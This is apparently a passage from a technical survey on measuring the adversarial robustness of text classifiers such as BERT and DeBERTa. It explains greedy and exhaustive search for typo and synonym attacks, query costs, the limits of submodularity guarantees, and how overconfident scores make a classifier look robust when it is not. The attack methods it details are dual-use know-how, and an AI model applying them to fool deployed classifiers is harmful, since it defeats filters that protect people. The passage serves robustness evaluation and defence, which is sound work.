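| "The movie was miserable", rules of Jones and colleagues | 4 | 431,842,320 | 2,331 |

Jones and colleagues estimated that an average review has 10^97 possible versions if every word can be edited, far too many for any computer to test one by one. Even a beam search that kept five candidates per round required too much computation with the full list of edits, so they limited the search to a few possible edits per word.

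Allowing edits at more positions can also multiply the number of queries. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any character to be inserted, deleted or replaced anywhere in the text. The largest set of possible single edits grew from 206 in Huang and colleagues' work to 33,742 for film reviews, and from 722 to 85,686 for news. Checking every one-character edit in a collection of fake news took 16 to 20 minutes per article, even with small, very fast networks that had a single convolutional layer. At two edits, exhaustive search ran out of time on all four collections.

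Charmer took little more than a minute per fake-news article, partly because it saves queries by trying replacements only at the positions that look most promising. Greedy selection alone can't explain this speed, because when only one edit is allowed, a greedy search that tries every edit makes as many queries as an exhaustive one.

### Early stopping and the texts that resist

Both formulas count the queries made by a search that never fools the classifier. A search that stops at its first success usually needs fewer. If s of the R candidates fool the classifier, and the search tries them in random order, it needs (R + 1) / (s + 1) queries on average to find the first. For the film review with 205 possible typos, that is 103 queries if one typo works and about 21 if nine do. If none works, the search has to try all 205 and then start another round.

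An exhaustive search that tries single edits before pairs uses the same number of queries as a greedy search on any text that one edit can break. The entire difference in query count comes from texts that no single edit can break.

In the 2019 results for undefended BERT on film reviews, about 10% of the reviews were misclassified from the start and took one query each. About 45% failed in the first round and 21% in the second. The remaining 25% survived both rounds and took the full number of queries. With the best word-recognition defence, 68% survived both rounds, so a test of the defended classifier uses far more of its queries on unsuccessful searches.

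The difference is much larger for exhaustive search. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* reports the average time this search took on BERT, separately for texts where it found a failure and texts where none existed. Each word had up to five candidate synonyms, and the search stopped at the first failure. The table gives seconds per text.

| Words replaced, at most | Long reviews, failure found | Long reviews, no failure | Short reviews, failure found | Short reviews, no failure |
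|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.89 | 3.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 246.54 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| 3 | 7.97 | 6,448.39 | 28.86 | 20.95 |
| 4 | – | – | 256.78 | 46.23 |

With up to three replacements in a long review, finding a failure took 8 seconds on average, while confirming that none existed took an hour and 47 minutes. About six in ten of the long reviews had no failure, and they accounted for more than 99.9% of the total time.

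The short reviews show the opposite pattern at three or more replacements, probably because the short reviews that survive the attack tend to have few replaceable words. A small edit set gives the attacker fewer chances to succeed and takes fewer queries to search. Texts that resist therefore need more queries than texts with equally large edit sets, but not always more than the rest of a collection.

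With character edits, the texts that resist attack can be the longer ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the news texts that withstood every one-character edit averaged 248 characters, against 221 for the rest. They suggest that changing one character affects the meaning of a long text less. Testing these texts takes more queries because they have more possible edits and the search never finds a successful edit that would let it stop early.

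Early stopping may reduce running time less than it reduces the number of queries, because an attack can score a whole round of candidates at once on a graphics processor, as Charmer does. Stopping in the middle of a round helps most when each query runs separately, as with a paid online service.

Published query counts often leave out the texts that take the most queries. Yoo and colleagues and Belde and colleagues, for example, average only over successful attacks. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023), a study of defences, treats the average number of queries as a measure of the attacker's effort that should rise as a classifier becomes more robust. That is reasonable if the average includes failed attacks.

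Leaving failed attacks out of the average query count can reverse a comparison between classifiers. Belde and colleagues attacked long film reviews by deleting each word in turn to find the most influential one and then trying synonyms for it. The attack succeeded on 99% of reviews against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with an average of 425 queries. Against DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, it succeeded on only 70%, with an average of 303. Going by these averages, DeBERTa took fewer queries to attack even though it resisted more often, but its average excludes the 30% of reviews on which the attack failed after trying every word it could.

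Suppose that a greedy attack at order three breaks 70% of a set of texts with 150 queries each and uses the full 613 queries on each of the rest. The average is 150 queries over the successes and 289 over all texts, and a tester planning a query budget needs the average over all texts.

A tester can also cap the number of queries per text. The cap saves the most queries on resistant texts, but it ends some searches that would have succeeded later, which makes the classifier look more robust than it would under the full attack. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* sets no cap, to test the defences as hard as possible.

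## What the score proves and how greedy search misses the worst case

Any failure that greedy search finds is real, but the search can make a text look robust when it isn't, because the classifier may get one of the untested versions wrong.

### Why the score is an upper bound

Take a text x with correct label y and edit set B(x), and let T(x) be the versions that the search queries, including the original. The search follows the rules of the test, so every member of T(x) also belongs to B(x). The worst result in a collection can't be worse than the worst result in a larger collection that contains it:

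min { 1[f(x′) = y] : x′ ∈ T(x) } ≥ min { 1[f(x′) = y] : x′ ∈ B(x) }

A robust text always survives the attack, so attack accuracy (the share of texts that survive) is at least as high as robust accuracy (the share that are robust) when both are measured on the same texts. The gap between them is the share of texts that survive even though some version the search never queried would fool the classifier.

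For BERT on film reviews, the 2019 two-edit figure of 24.6% means at least 75.4% of the reviews have a version with at most two typos that BERT misclassifies. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 24.6%. For this reason, Jones and colleagues call attack accuracy a "possibly loose" upper bound.

At order one, T(x) equals B(x) for a search that tries every permitted edit, unless the search stops early at a failure. BERT's 45.8% accuracy after one edit is therefore its exact robust accuracy on the tested reviews.

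After one edit, BERT scored 75.0% with the best word-recognition defence and 67.0% with a spell checker, and that ranking is reliable apart from sampling error. After two edits, it scored 68.0% and 55.0%, but both scores are upper bounds. The true ranking could be the reverse if greedy search missed many more failures against word recognition than against the spell checker.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, make the same distinction for attacks that rephrase financial news. A successful attack proves that the classifier is vulnerable, while a failed attack shows only that the candidates it tested didn't work, so they recommend reporting the search procedure alongside failed attacks. By their formula, if an attack fails on all of n independently drawn texts, then with confidence 1 − δ it would succeed on at most 1 −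 δ^(1/n) of all such texts. For 200 texts and 95% confidence, the limit is 1.5%. This limit applies only to the attack tested, and a better search might still succeed on many more texts.

### The number of edits needed

Some studies report how many edits an attack took to succeed. If greedy search fools the classifier with j edits, the minimum number needed is at most j.

The edit count is exact when greedy search succeeds with one or two edits. The search tries every edit on its own before it tries any pair, so if it needs two edits, no single edit would have worked. At three or more edits, the count can be too high because the search has tested only some of the pairs. For example, a text that it breaks with three edits may need only two.

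### Conditions for the bound

The proof applies to two accuracies measured on the same texts. Attack accuracy on a small sample can fall below robust accuracy on the whole population by chance. Suppose that robust accuracy over all reviews is 30% and that greedy search would score 32% on them. In a random sample of 200 reviews, greedy search will score below 30% about a quarter of the time.

The classifier must also give the same answer every time for the same text. Some networks keep dropout on during prediction, so a random share of their units is disabled on each run. Such a classifier might mislabel any given version of a review on one run in 1,000. The greedy attack on the "triumph" review with swaps, drops and additions can take 1,878 queries, which gives an 85% chance of at least one random error. The attack would then count the review as a failure even though no edit had a real effect.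 A tester can avoid this by switching the randomness off or by rerunning each apparent failure several times.

Finally, the edits must leave the correct label unchanged. If some edits change it, the inequality still holds as arithmetic, but some of the counted failures are not real errors. In the 2019 human check by Pruthi and colleagues, 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews kept their sentiment. The two-edit attack lowered BERT's accuracy by 65.7 points, to 24.6%. If 4% of those failures came from edits that changed the sentiment, the corrected accuracy would be at most 27.2%. It would be lower if a different edit could fool BERT on the same reviews without changing their sentiment.

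With a sample of only 50 reviews, the true share of invalid edits could be as high as 14%, which would raise the corrected figure to about 34%. But one of the 50 unedited reviews also failed to match its label, so the two groups differed by one review. The condition seems to hold well enough for internal typos.

Word substitutions are riskier because they can change or obscure a text's correct label. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, asked three film fans to label 100 reviews in which their attack had replaced words. The majority label matched the original for 78% of these reviews, compared with 87% for unedited ones. Some of the apparent damage from such an attack may therefore come from edits that changed or obscured the review's sentiment, rather than from classifier mistakes.

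### A missed pair

An invented example shows how greedy search overlooks a failure. A review has two possible labels, and the test allows three edits, a, b and c, each to a different word. The attack may combine two of them.

| Edits | Confidence | Margin | Queried by greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 2.44 | yes |
| a | 0.70 | 0.85 | yes; kept |
| b | 0.85 | 1.73 | yes |
| c | 0.88 | 1.99 | yes |
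| a and b | 0.62 | 0.49 | yes |
| a and c | 0.58 | 0.32 | yes |
| b and c | 0.35 | −0.62 | no |

Edit a leaves the lowest confidence in the first round, so the search keeps it. In the second round it tries a with b and a with c. Both pairs leave confidence above one half, so the search labels the review robust. But b and c together would have fooled the classifier. Exhaustive search needs seven queries here and greedy search needs six, because greedy search never tests b with c.

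Pairs like b and c can arise when two words give the classifier the same evidence. Suppose b misspells "witty" and c misspells "hilarious". While either word is intact, the classifier still has a clear sign that the review is positive, so each typo does little damage alone. Misspelling both removes that evidence. Greedy search can miss the pair because it scores each edit by its effect on the current text.

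With an order of three, the search would then add b to a and c. If that also fooled the classifier, the attack would succeed with three edits when two are enough.

There is no general limit on how much such misses can distort a score. If every text in a test were like this one, attack accuracy would be 100% and robust accuracy would be zero. Only an exhaustive search or a proof of robustness can show how common such texts are in real data.

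A better search can't remove the problem for all classifiers without much more computation. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) prove in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the text. Their proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to a target.

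The puzzle becomes an attack if each number is represented by a word that adds that number to a total, and each word has one replacement that adds zero. The score of the correct label is the squared distance between the total and the target. The attacker can reduce this score to zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method that always found the best edits would also solve subset sum quickly.

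The puzzle lets the attacker edit any number of words, and as far as anyone knows, the result rules out a fast exact method for that case. Exhaustive search still takes polynomial time at a fixed order such as two, so exact tests remain possible at low orders.

### When greedy search is exact

Greedy search always finds the worst case if edits to different words lower the margin by independent amounts that add up. For example, an edit that lowers the margin by 0.7 on its own would also lower it by 0.7 after any edits to other words. The best attack of order m then takes the most damaging edit for each word and applies the m that lower the margin most. Greedy search picks these same edits, starting with the most damaging. If they don't bring the margin below zero, no other combination of m edits can.

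Functions that add up in this way are called modular. Greedy selection is optimal for modular functions, a general result that *Approximate Submodularity and Its Implications in Discrete Optimization* (2019) traces to work published in 1971. The result covers both the limit on the total number of edits and the rule of one edit per word.

A two-label classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each word meets the condition. For this classifier, ranking by confidence works as well as ranking by margin, apart from rounding. The condition applies only to edits in different words. Two typos in the same word may do no more harm than one, since either alone could make the word unrecognisable.

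If the effects of b and c on the margin in the example had been additive, the two edits together would have lowered it by 0.71 + 0.45 = 1.16 and left a confidence of 0.78. They actually lowered the margin by 3.06.

With three or more labels, greedy search can miss a failure even when every word has a fixed weight, because the margin is the lead over the closest rival label only. Suppose the correct label of a business story leads sport by 2.0 and technology by 2.5. One edit cuts the lead over sport by 1.2, and two others each cut the lead over technology by 1.3. The search keeps the sport edit because it leaves a margin of 0.8, while either technology edit leaves 1.2. Adding either technology edit on its own then doesn't change the label, although the two together, without the sport edit, would have put technology ahead by 0.1.

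A tester can avoid this by running a separate greedy search against each rival label and ranking edits by their effect on the lead over that label alone. If the effects are additive, each search is exact.

### Diminishing returns

Neural networks rarely treat words as independent, so researchers have looked for a weaker condition that still says something about greedy search. The usual candidate is submodularity, or diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the amount by which a set of edits S lowers the margin. The function is submodular if, for any set A contained in a larger set B and any edit e outside B,

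f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

An edit must therefore do at least as much extra damage to a lightly edited text as to a heavily edited one. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) illustrates this with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new sensor adds less coverage when there are already many others, because its disc overlaps with theirs. Similarly, in the earlier example review, the typo "shrap" did about a quarter less damage after "clveer" than on its own.

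If f is also monotone, meaning extra edits never reduce the total damage, greedy search has a performance guarantee. Suppose the best set of m edits lowers the margin by V, and greedy search has so far lowered it by g.

1. Adding all m of the best edits to the current text would bring the total damage to at least V, a gain of at least V − g.
2. Under diminishing returns, this joint gain is no larger than the sum of the gains from adding each edit separately.
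3. At least one of the edits must therefore gain (V − g)/m or more by itself, and greedy search picks an edit at least that good.

Each round closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap to V, so after m rounds greedy search has achieved at least 1 − (1 − 1/m)^m of V. This guarantee is 75% for m = 2 and about 70% for m = 3. It falls as m grows but never drops below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that the bound holds regardless of the number of options.

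The guarantee is stronger when edits overlap little. If no edit can lose more than a fraction κ of the effect it has alone, greedy search achieves at least (1 − e^(−κ))/κ of the maximum possible damage. That is at least 88% when κ is 0.25, roughly the fraction "shrap" lost. When κ is zero, the effects add up and greedy search achieves the maximum damage.

The proof assumes that the search can always add any of the best edits. A limit of one edit per word breaks this assumption when a word has several possible edits, because keeping one blocks the others. *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (Feldman and Ward, 2026) gives the guarantee for such rules as one half. A matroid is a family of permitted sets, such as those allowed by a size limit, a limit of one choice per group, or both.

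Suppose one word can have either of two typos, which lower the margin by 1.1 and 1.0, and a typo in a second word lowers it by 1.0. The second word's typo adds nothing to the stronger typo's effect, so together they lower the margin by 1.1. It adds its full effect to the weaker typo's, so that pair lowers the margin by 2.0. Greedy search takes the stronger typo first and achieves 55% of the largest possible reduction.

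### What Lei and colleagues proved

Lei and colleagues set out to show that diminishing returns are a natural assumption for text classifiers. They define f(S) as the highest score for a chosen wrong label that the attacker can reach by replacing any of the words in S. f is monotone because the attacker can always leave a word unchanged. They state that f is also submodular for two simplified networks.

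One is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words and keeps the highest value that each filter produces anywhere in the text. Their theorem assumes that:

- the network has no dropout and no softmax;
- the windows don't overlap;
- the final layer gives no filter a negative weight;
- the attacker uses only replacements that don't lower the value of any filter.

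The other is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a memory. Here the memory is a single number, the network's weights are positive, and the update function never decreases and flattens out as its input grows.

The convolutional theorem needs narrower conditions than these. Its proof covers filters that read one word at a time, then extends the result to wider windows by treating each window as one unit. Diminishing returns can fail if an attacker edits the words in a window separately. Suppose a filter reads two words and outputs the amount by which their combined value exceeds 1.5, or zero if it doesn't. The combined value starts at zero, and replacing either word adds 1. One replacement leaves the output at zero, but both together raise it to 0.5. The second edit therefore adds more than the first, even though the network meets all the listed conditions.

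The proof also fails when a word has several replacements, because it treats the difference between two maxima as the maximum of the differences. In one counterexample, three filters each read one word at a time. The first word has one replacement that raises the first two filters by 1 and another that raises only the third filter by 1. Replacing the second word can raise the first filter by 1, and replacing the third word can raise the second filter by 1. Adding the second word leaves the best total at 2 when only the first word is already available, but raises it from 2 to 3 when the first and third are.

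The convolutional result therefore holds for filters that read single words and for words with one replacement each. The recurrent result doesn't have this problem, because each replacement affects the network through a single number, so the best replacement for a word stays the same whatever changes are made to other words. Submodularity then follows from a rule listed by Dutta and colleagues, that applying a nondecreasing concave function to a monotone submodular function gives another submodular function.

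In their experiments, Lei and colleagues attacked ordinary networks that don't meet the conditions of either theorem. The convolutional network processed three words at a time, and the recurrent one had 512 hidden units. The tasks were detecting fake news, filtering spam and judging the sentiment of Yelp reviews. An attack that rephrased whole sentences and then replaced up to 20% of the words lowered the convolutional network's accuracy at detecting fake news from 93.1% to 35.4%, and the recurrent network's from 93.3% to 16.5%.

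They also compared three search methods on the convolutional network, using the same word replacements for each and no sentence changes. The first was ordinary greedy search. The second used the gradient to estimate each replacement's effect in advance and assumed that the effects add up. The third, their own, used the gradient to choose up to five influential words and then tried combinations of replacements for them. The table shows each method's success rate when it could replace up to 20% of the words.

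| Texts | Greedy | Gradient estimate | Up to five words at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4 | 12.8 | 45.4 |
| Emails | 24.9 | 3.4 | 45.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 45.0 | 9.1 | 55.9 |

Trying word replacements together found 11 to 20 percentage points more failures than greedy search, in about a quarter of the time. The classifier ran with 5% dropout during the attack, and Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise partly explains the result, because it can hide the effect of a single replacement more easily than the combined effect of five. The experiment can't separate the effect of noise from failures that greedy search would miss even on a deterministic classifier because it overlooks combinations.

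The gradient method would be optimal if its estimates were accurate and the effects of the edits added up, so its poor results are a reason for caution about the additive case. Lei and colleagues blame the estimates, which describe only very small changes to a word's internal representation, while even a synonym's representation can be far from the original word's.

### Why 63% of the damage may not be enough

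Even where the guarantee holds, it covers how far the margin drops, not whether the label changes. Suppose a text has a margin of 2.0 and the best pair of edits lowers it by 2.4, which changes the label. At order two, greedy search is guaranteed a drop of at least 1.8, which would leave a margin of 0.2 and a correct answer. At high orders, the guaranteed drop is only about 1.5 for the same best drop.

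Greedy search can miss a successful attack even when edits obey diminishing returns. Suppose a text has a margin of 2.0 and the attack can make two edits. Edit a alone lowers the margin by 1.3, and b and c each lower it by 1.2. Edits b and c don't overlap, so together they lower it by 2.4, but a overlaps with both, so a and either of the others lower it by only 1.9. Greedy search picks a first and ends at a margin of 0.1, with 79% of the largest possible reduction. The text then counts as robust, although b and c together would have lowered the margin to −0.4.

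The guarantee is more useful when the attack clearly fails, because it can then prove that no pair of edits fools the classifier. If a text has a margin of 3.0 and greedy search at order two lowers it by only 1.2, the best pair can lower it by at most 1.2 / 0.75 = 1.6. Under the weaker guarantee for words with several possible edits, the limit is 2.4. Both limits are below 3.0, so no pair can fool the classifier. But this proof holds only if the margin has diminishing returns, and checking that exactly takes at least as much work as testing the pairs.

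The missed pair in the first example doesn't show diminishing returns. Edit c lowers confidence by 0.04 on the original text but by 0.50 after edit b, from 0.85 to 0.35. Submodularity would require the second drop to be no larger than the first. The margin isn't submodular either, since c lowers it by 0.45 alone and by 2.35 after b.

Researchers have extended the guarantee to functions that break the rule to a limited degree. The submodularity ratio γ is the sum of the edits' separate effects divided by their joint effect, for whichever group of edits and starting text makes this value smallest. It equals 1 for a submodular function. According to Feldman and Ward, greedy search under a size limit achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best result. For b and c, the separate effects on confidence total 0.11 and the joint effect is 0.57, so γ is at most 0.19 and the guarantee is at most 18%. Greedy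 search achieved 60% of the best possible drop in confidence, which was still too little.

*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) builds its attack on this weaker assumption. But when each word can be edited only once, the assumption can fail to protect greedy search from poor results. Feldman and Ward construct a case in which two options compete for one slot. Greedy search takes the one with the largest immediate effect and so loses the other, which would have made all the remaining choices more valuable. For any γ below 1, greedy search's share of the best result shrinks towards zero as the number of choices grows. In a text, the equivalent would be a word with one synonym that does moderate damage at once and another that makes every later edit more harmful.

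### Do real classifiers have diminishing returns?

Liu and colleagues checked whether the attack's score was submodular on 100 texts from each of three collections, using a different classifier for each collection. It was submodular for only one of the 300 texts. They also give an example of a violation from BERT, trained on long film reviews, where the score is the probability of the negative label. Replacing one word with "get" raised this probability by about 0.0000029 in the original text, and by about 0.0000048 after another word had been replaced with "cinema".

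Greedy search is less flawed than the count of one in 300 suggests, because a single violation anywhere in the edit set, however small, disqualifies a text. In the BERT example, the two replacements together lowered a margin of about 10.6 by only 0.26.

The number of violations also depends on measuring confidence as a probability. Suppose that two edits each lower a margin of 2.44 by exactly 1, whatever else has changed. Greedy search is exact in this case, but confidence falls from 0.92 to 0.81 with the first edit and to 0.61 with the second. The second drop is larger than the first (0.20 versus 0.11), so confidence violates diminishing returns even though the margin doesn't. Some of the 299 violations may come from the softmax function in this way. The BERT example doesn't, because "get" also lowered the margin more after "cinema" (by 0.16) than before it (by 0.11).

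Counting the attacks that fail because of greedy search is a more practical measure of the harm. Liu and colleagues compared greedy search with a search that can also undo or exchange earlier replacements, on six combinations of classifier and dataset. The more flexible search succeeded more often in all six, by 0.1 to 3.0 percentage points. Greedy search missed a successful attack on at least that share of texts in each case, because the flexible search can miss some too.

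## When confidence gives the search no guidance

Greedy search depends on differences in confidence. If all six first-round swaps in "A sharp and clever film" had left the classifier equally confident, the search could not have used confidence to choose "clveer" over the other five.

Confidence can stop guiding the search even when the classifier's answers don't change. If the developer divides both logits by 0.01 before turning them into probabilities, the lowest margin in the first round goes from 0.49 to 49, and in 32-bit arithmetic all six confidences round to exactly 1. The pseudocode given earlier breaks ties by keeping the first edit, here "sahrp". In round two it tries "sahrp" with each swap in "clever" and "film", so it never tries "shrap" with "clveer", the pair that fooled the classifier. The review then counts as robust unless one of the combinations with "sahrp" fools the classifier.

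### Rescaled scores

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, measured this effect on trained classifiers. They divided the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax function:

P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c / T) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ / T)

Here l_c is the logit of label c for the text x, and the sum runs over all labels. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A low temperature pushes the top label's probability towards 1, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, so the predicted labels stay the same.

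The experiments covered BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The texts were film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes collection (two labels), news stories (four labels) and tweets (six emotion labels). The four attacks came from TextAttack and used its default settings. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, BAE replaces them with words that BERT predicts, and DeepWordBug edits characters.

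The table shows DeBERTa's results on film reviews, in per cent. Mean confidence is the model's average confidence in its predicted label on unedited reviews, whether or not that label is correct.

| Scores | Mean confidence | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.08 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Overconfident (low T) | 99.98 | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
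| Overconfident, recalibrated | 90.36 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
| Underconfident (high T) | 50.00007 | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
| Underconfident, recalibrated | 50.00004 | 31.52 | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 |
| Underconfident, T tuned by attack | – | 31.44 | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 |

Every row describes the same network with the same predictions and 88.96% accuracy on unedited reviews, so its robust accuracy is the same throughout. The attack on the unchanged scores reduced accuracy to 17.82%, so robust accuracy under TextFooler's rules is at most that. The 54.35% figure therefore overstates it by at least 36.5 percentage points, and the DeepWordBug figure of 65.60% is at least 45.5 points too high. Overconfidence also raised the other two models' accuracy under TextFooler, from 17.01% to 53.63% for RoBERTa and from 21.01% to 45.84% for BERT.

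Recalibration means choosing the temperature that best fits the classifier's probabilities to the correct labels of a validation set. Raina and colleagues attacked a recalibrated copy of the classifier, then gave the resulting adversarial texts to the original. Those texts fool both versions because both predict the same label for any given text. Setting the temperature requires the logits and some labelled texts, but no attack queries.

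Recalibration failed on the underconfident version, whose mean confidence was still 50.00004% afterwards. Raina and colleagues suggest that the useful temperatures lie in a narrow range, between 0 and 1, which gradient descent has trouble finding. The loss is also almost flat when all the probabilities are near one half, so gradient descent probably had as little guidance as the attack did.

Their second method, which worked better, tries several temperatures and keeps the one at which DeepWordBug is most effective on validation texts. This takes many more queries. They also tried Platt scaling, a more flexible kind of recalibration, but found it unstable. On the underconfident version, it raised accuracy under TextFooler to 70.33%, making the illusion of robustness far worse.

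### Overconfidence from training

A developer can also create this false appearance of robustness by accident. Raina and colleagues first noticed it in DDi, a form of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on worst-case changes to its inputs. They traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, which gives every training update the same length.

DDi with normalisation produced a mean confidence of 99.97%, compared with 97.16% with gradient clipping, which shortens only the longest updates. Normalisation had the same effect on standard training, probably because ordinary updates shrink as the classifier fits its data, while normalised updates keep pushing the logits apart.

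The next table gives accuracy under attack for four ways of training DeBERTa, all with normalisation. PGD and ASCC are other kinds of adversarial training.

| Training | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.22 | 18.79 | 59.10 | 21.11 |
| DDi | 56.54 | 18.36 | 66.73 | 22.89 |
| PGD | 58.02 | 17.73 | 67.02 | 25.74 |
| ASCC | 54.32 | 15.13 | 67.43 | 26.80 |

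After recalibration, none of the three kinds of adversarial training beat standard training under TextFooler, though all three kept a small lead under DeepWordBug. Without normalisation, recalibration hardly changed the accuracies of standard training, PGD and ASCC. Recalibration therefore doesn't greatly lower every classifier's accuracy, so a large drop is a sign of misleading scores.

Testing a model on texts that fooled another classifier is a weaker check than recalibrating the model and attacking it directly. When Raina and colleagues gave the DDi model the texts that TextFooler had found against a standard model, it labelled 52.47% correctly. A direct attack on the recalibrated DDi model reduced its accuracy to 18.36%.

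They also found that training at a high temperature seems to improve robustness. Training with normalisation at a temperature of 200 raised recalibrated accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while lowering accuracy on unedited reviews by one point. Their explanation is that the network compensates for the high temperature by moving its logits further apart, so an attack has to shift them further. On the full news collection, however, training at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.46% to 23.50%.

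### Rounding, ties and acceptance rules

Raina and colleagues explain the illusion by the narrow range of confidences, which they say gives an attack a noisy signal. For a classifier with two labels, that can't be the whole explanation. If m is the margin, the confidence at temperature T is

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−m / T))

At any positive temperature, a lower margin means a lower confidence, so a search that only compares confidences would make the same choices at every temperature if the computer stored exact numbers. The narrow range of confidences harms the search only because computers round them.

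TextAttack's *classification goal function* turns logits into probabilities, normally stored as 32-bit numbers. Once the margin divided by T passes about 17, the correct label's probability rounds to 1, and the score TextAttack computes from it is zero. The wrong label's probability is then about 0.00000004 and would still differ between edits, but the search doesn't use it.

A rough calculation suggests that this happened to most texts in the overconfident test. Mean confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%, so the average shortfall from certainty shrank about 150-fold. If margins near zero are fairly evenly spread, the shortfall is roughly proportional to the temperature T, so T would be near 0.01. At that temperature, confidence rounds to 1 for any text whose original margin is above about 0.17, equivalent to an ordinary confidence of just 0.54. Edits to such a text would then all get the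 same score until one brought it very close to a wrong answer.

The underconfident version also loses detail to rounding, but less. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so a mean confidence of 0.5000007 is only about 12 steps above 0.5. Two edits tie if their margins differ by much less than a twelfth of the average margin. The search can still rank a very damaging edit above a mild one, which fits the small rise under TextFooler, from 17.82% to 20.98%.

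Raina and colleagues test this more directly in an appendix to the paper. TextFooler and PWWS begin by ranking a text's words by their influence on the classifier. The appendix compares the rankings from the ordinary and overconfident versions of the classifier on film reviews, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS.

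TextFooler ranks words by the confidence left after removing each one. With two labels and exact arithmetic, its correlation would be 1, so a value of 0.29 points to rounding and ties. TextAttack has no rule for ordering tied words, so their order no longer reflects their influence. The PWWS figure is harder to interpret because its ranking multiplies two functions of the scores, and the order of these products can change with temperature even in exact arithmetic.

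How a search handles edits that leave confidence unchanged may matter more than the order in which it tries words. A common rule keeps a replacement only if it lowers confidence. As long as replacements leave confidence at exactly 1, a search with this rule keeps none of them, so an attack meant to combine many edits tests each one alone on the original text. It succeeds only if a single replacement changes the label, regardless of word order. A search without the rule keeps arbitrary edits, which may still change the label as they accumulate.

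Raina and colleagues measured the change in ranking but not the effect of an acceptance rule, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Accuracy under BAE rose by only about six points, perhaps because BERT's suggestions don't have to be synonyms and one substitution is often enough to change the prediction.

### More than two labels

With three or more labels, temperature can change the exact ranking of edits. Suppose one edit to a business story leaves the correct label's logit 0.8 above that of sport and 5.0 above those of two other topics. A second edit leaves it 2.0 above all three. At a temperature of 1, confidence in the correct label is 0.68 after the first edit and 0.71 after the second, so the search keeps the first. At a temperature of 10, the confidences are 0.32 and 0.29, so the search keeps the second, although the first brings the story much closer to a wrong answer.

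At very high temperatures, confidence depends on the correct label's average lead over the other labels. At very low temperatures, it depends almost entirely on the margin, which is the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. Without rounding, an overconfident classifier would therefore guide a greedy search better than an ordinary one.

The news results fit this account. Underconfidence raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.63% to 59.17%, a much larger rise than with two labels. Overconfidence raised it to 84.79%. That rise must come mainly from rounding and ties, because the exact ranking would have improved. But the number of labels can't be the only factor. On tweets classified into six emotions, underconfidence raised accuracy only from 5.77% to 6.78%, and overconfidence raised it to 16.62%.

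### When edits really have no effect

A flat confidence signal can also be genuine. In the word-recognition defence of Pruthi and colleagues, a semi-character network corrects the text before it reaches the classifier. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter, and counts of the letters in between, regardless of their order. From this and the surrounding words, it predicts the intended word from a vocabulary of 10,000.

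"Beautiful" and "beuatiful" have the same first letter, last letter and inner letters, so the network receives the same input for both. If it also replaces unrecognised words with a neutral "a", no number of internal swaps can change what reaches the classifier. BERT with this defence was 88.3% accurate on film reviews with no swaps, one swap or two. Because of this design, attack accuracy equals robust accuracy for internal swaps.

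Two of the BiLSTM classifiers lost 0.1 or 0.2 points at two swaps with the same defence, which shouldn't be possible. Small variations between runs are the likely cause. In the same results, another defended classifier scored 78.8% on unedited reviews and 78.9% after one swap, although an attack can't raise accuracy if the test counts the original text.

If the defence leaves unrecognised words unchanged, swaps in those words still reach the classifier. In that setting, BERT's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.5% after one swap and to 83.9% after two.

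Pruthi and colleagues propose sensitivity as a measure of how many different inputs an attacker can create. For each sentence, they pick one word at random, apply every permitted edit of a given kind, and run the recogniser on all n edited sentences. Sensitivity is the number of distinct inputs that reach the classifier divided by n, averaged over sentences. The table gives sensitivity in per cent for classifiers that read characters or word pieces, and the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong when most words contain a typo.

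| Unrecognised words | Word errors | Swaps | Drops | Additions | Keyboard | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on unchanged | 10.2 | 39.6 | 35.3 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 30.3 |
| Sent to a second, broader model | 6.9 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 1.3 | 11.6 | 14.7 |
| Replaced with "a" | 10.6 | 17.5 | 19.7 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

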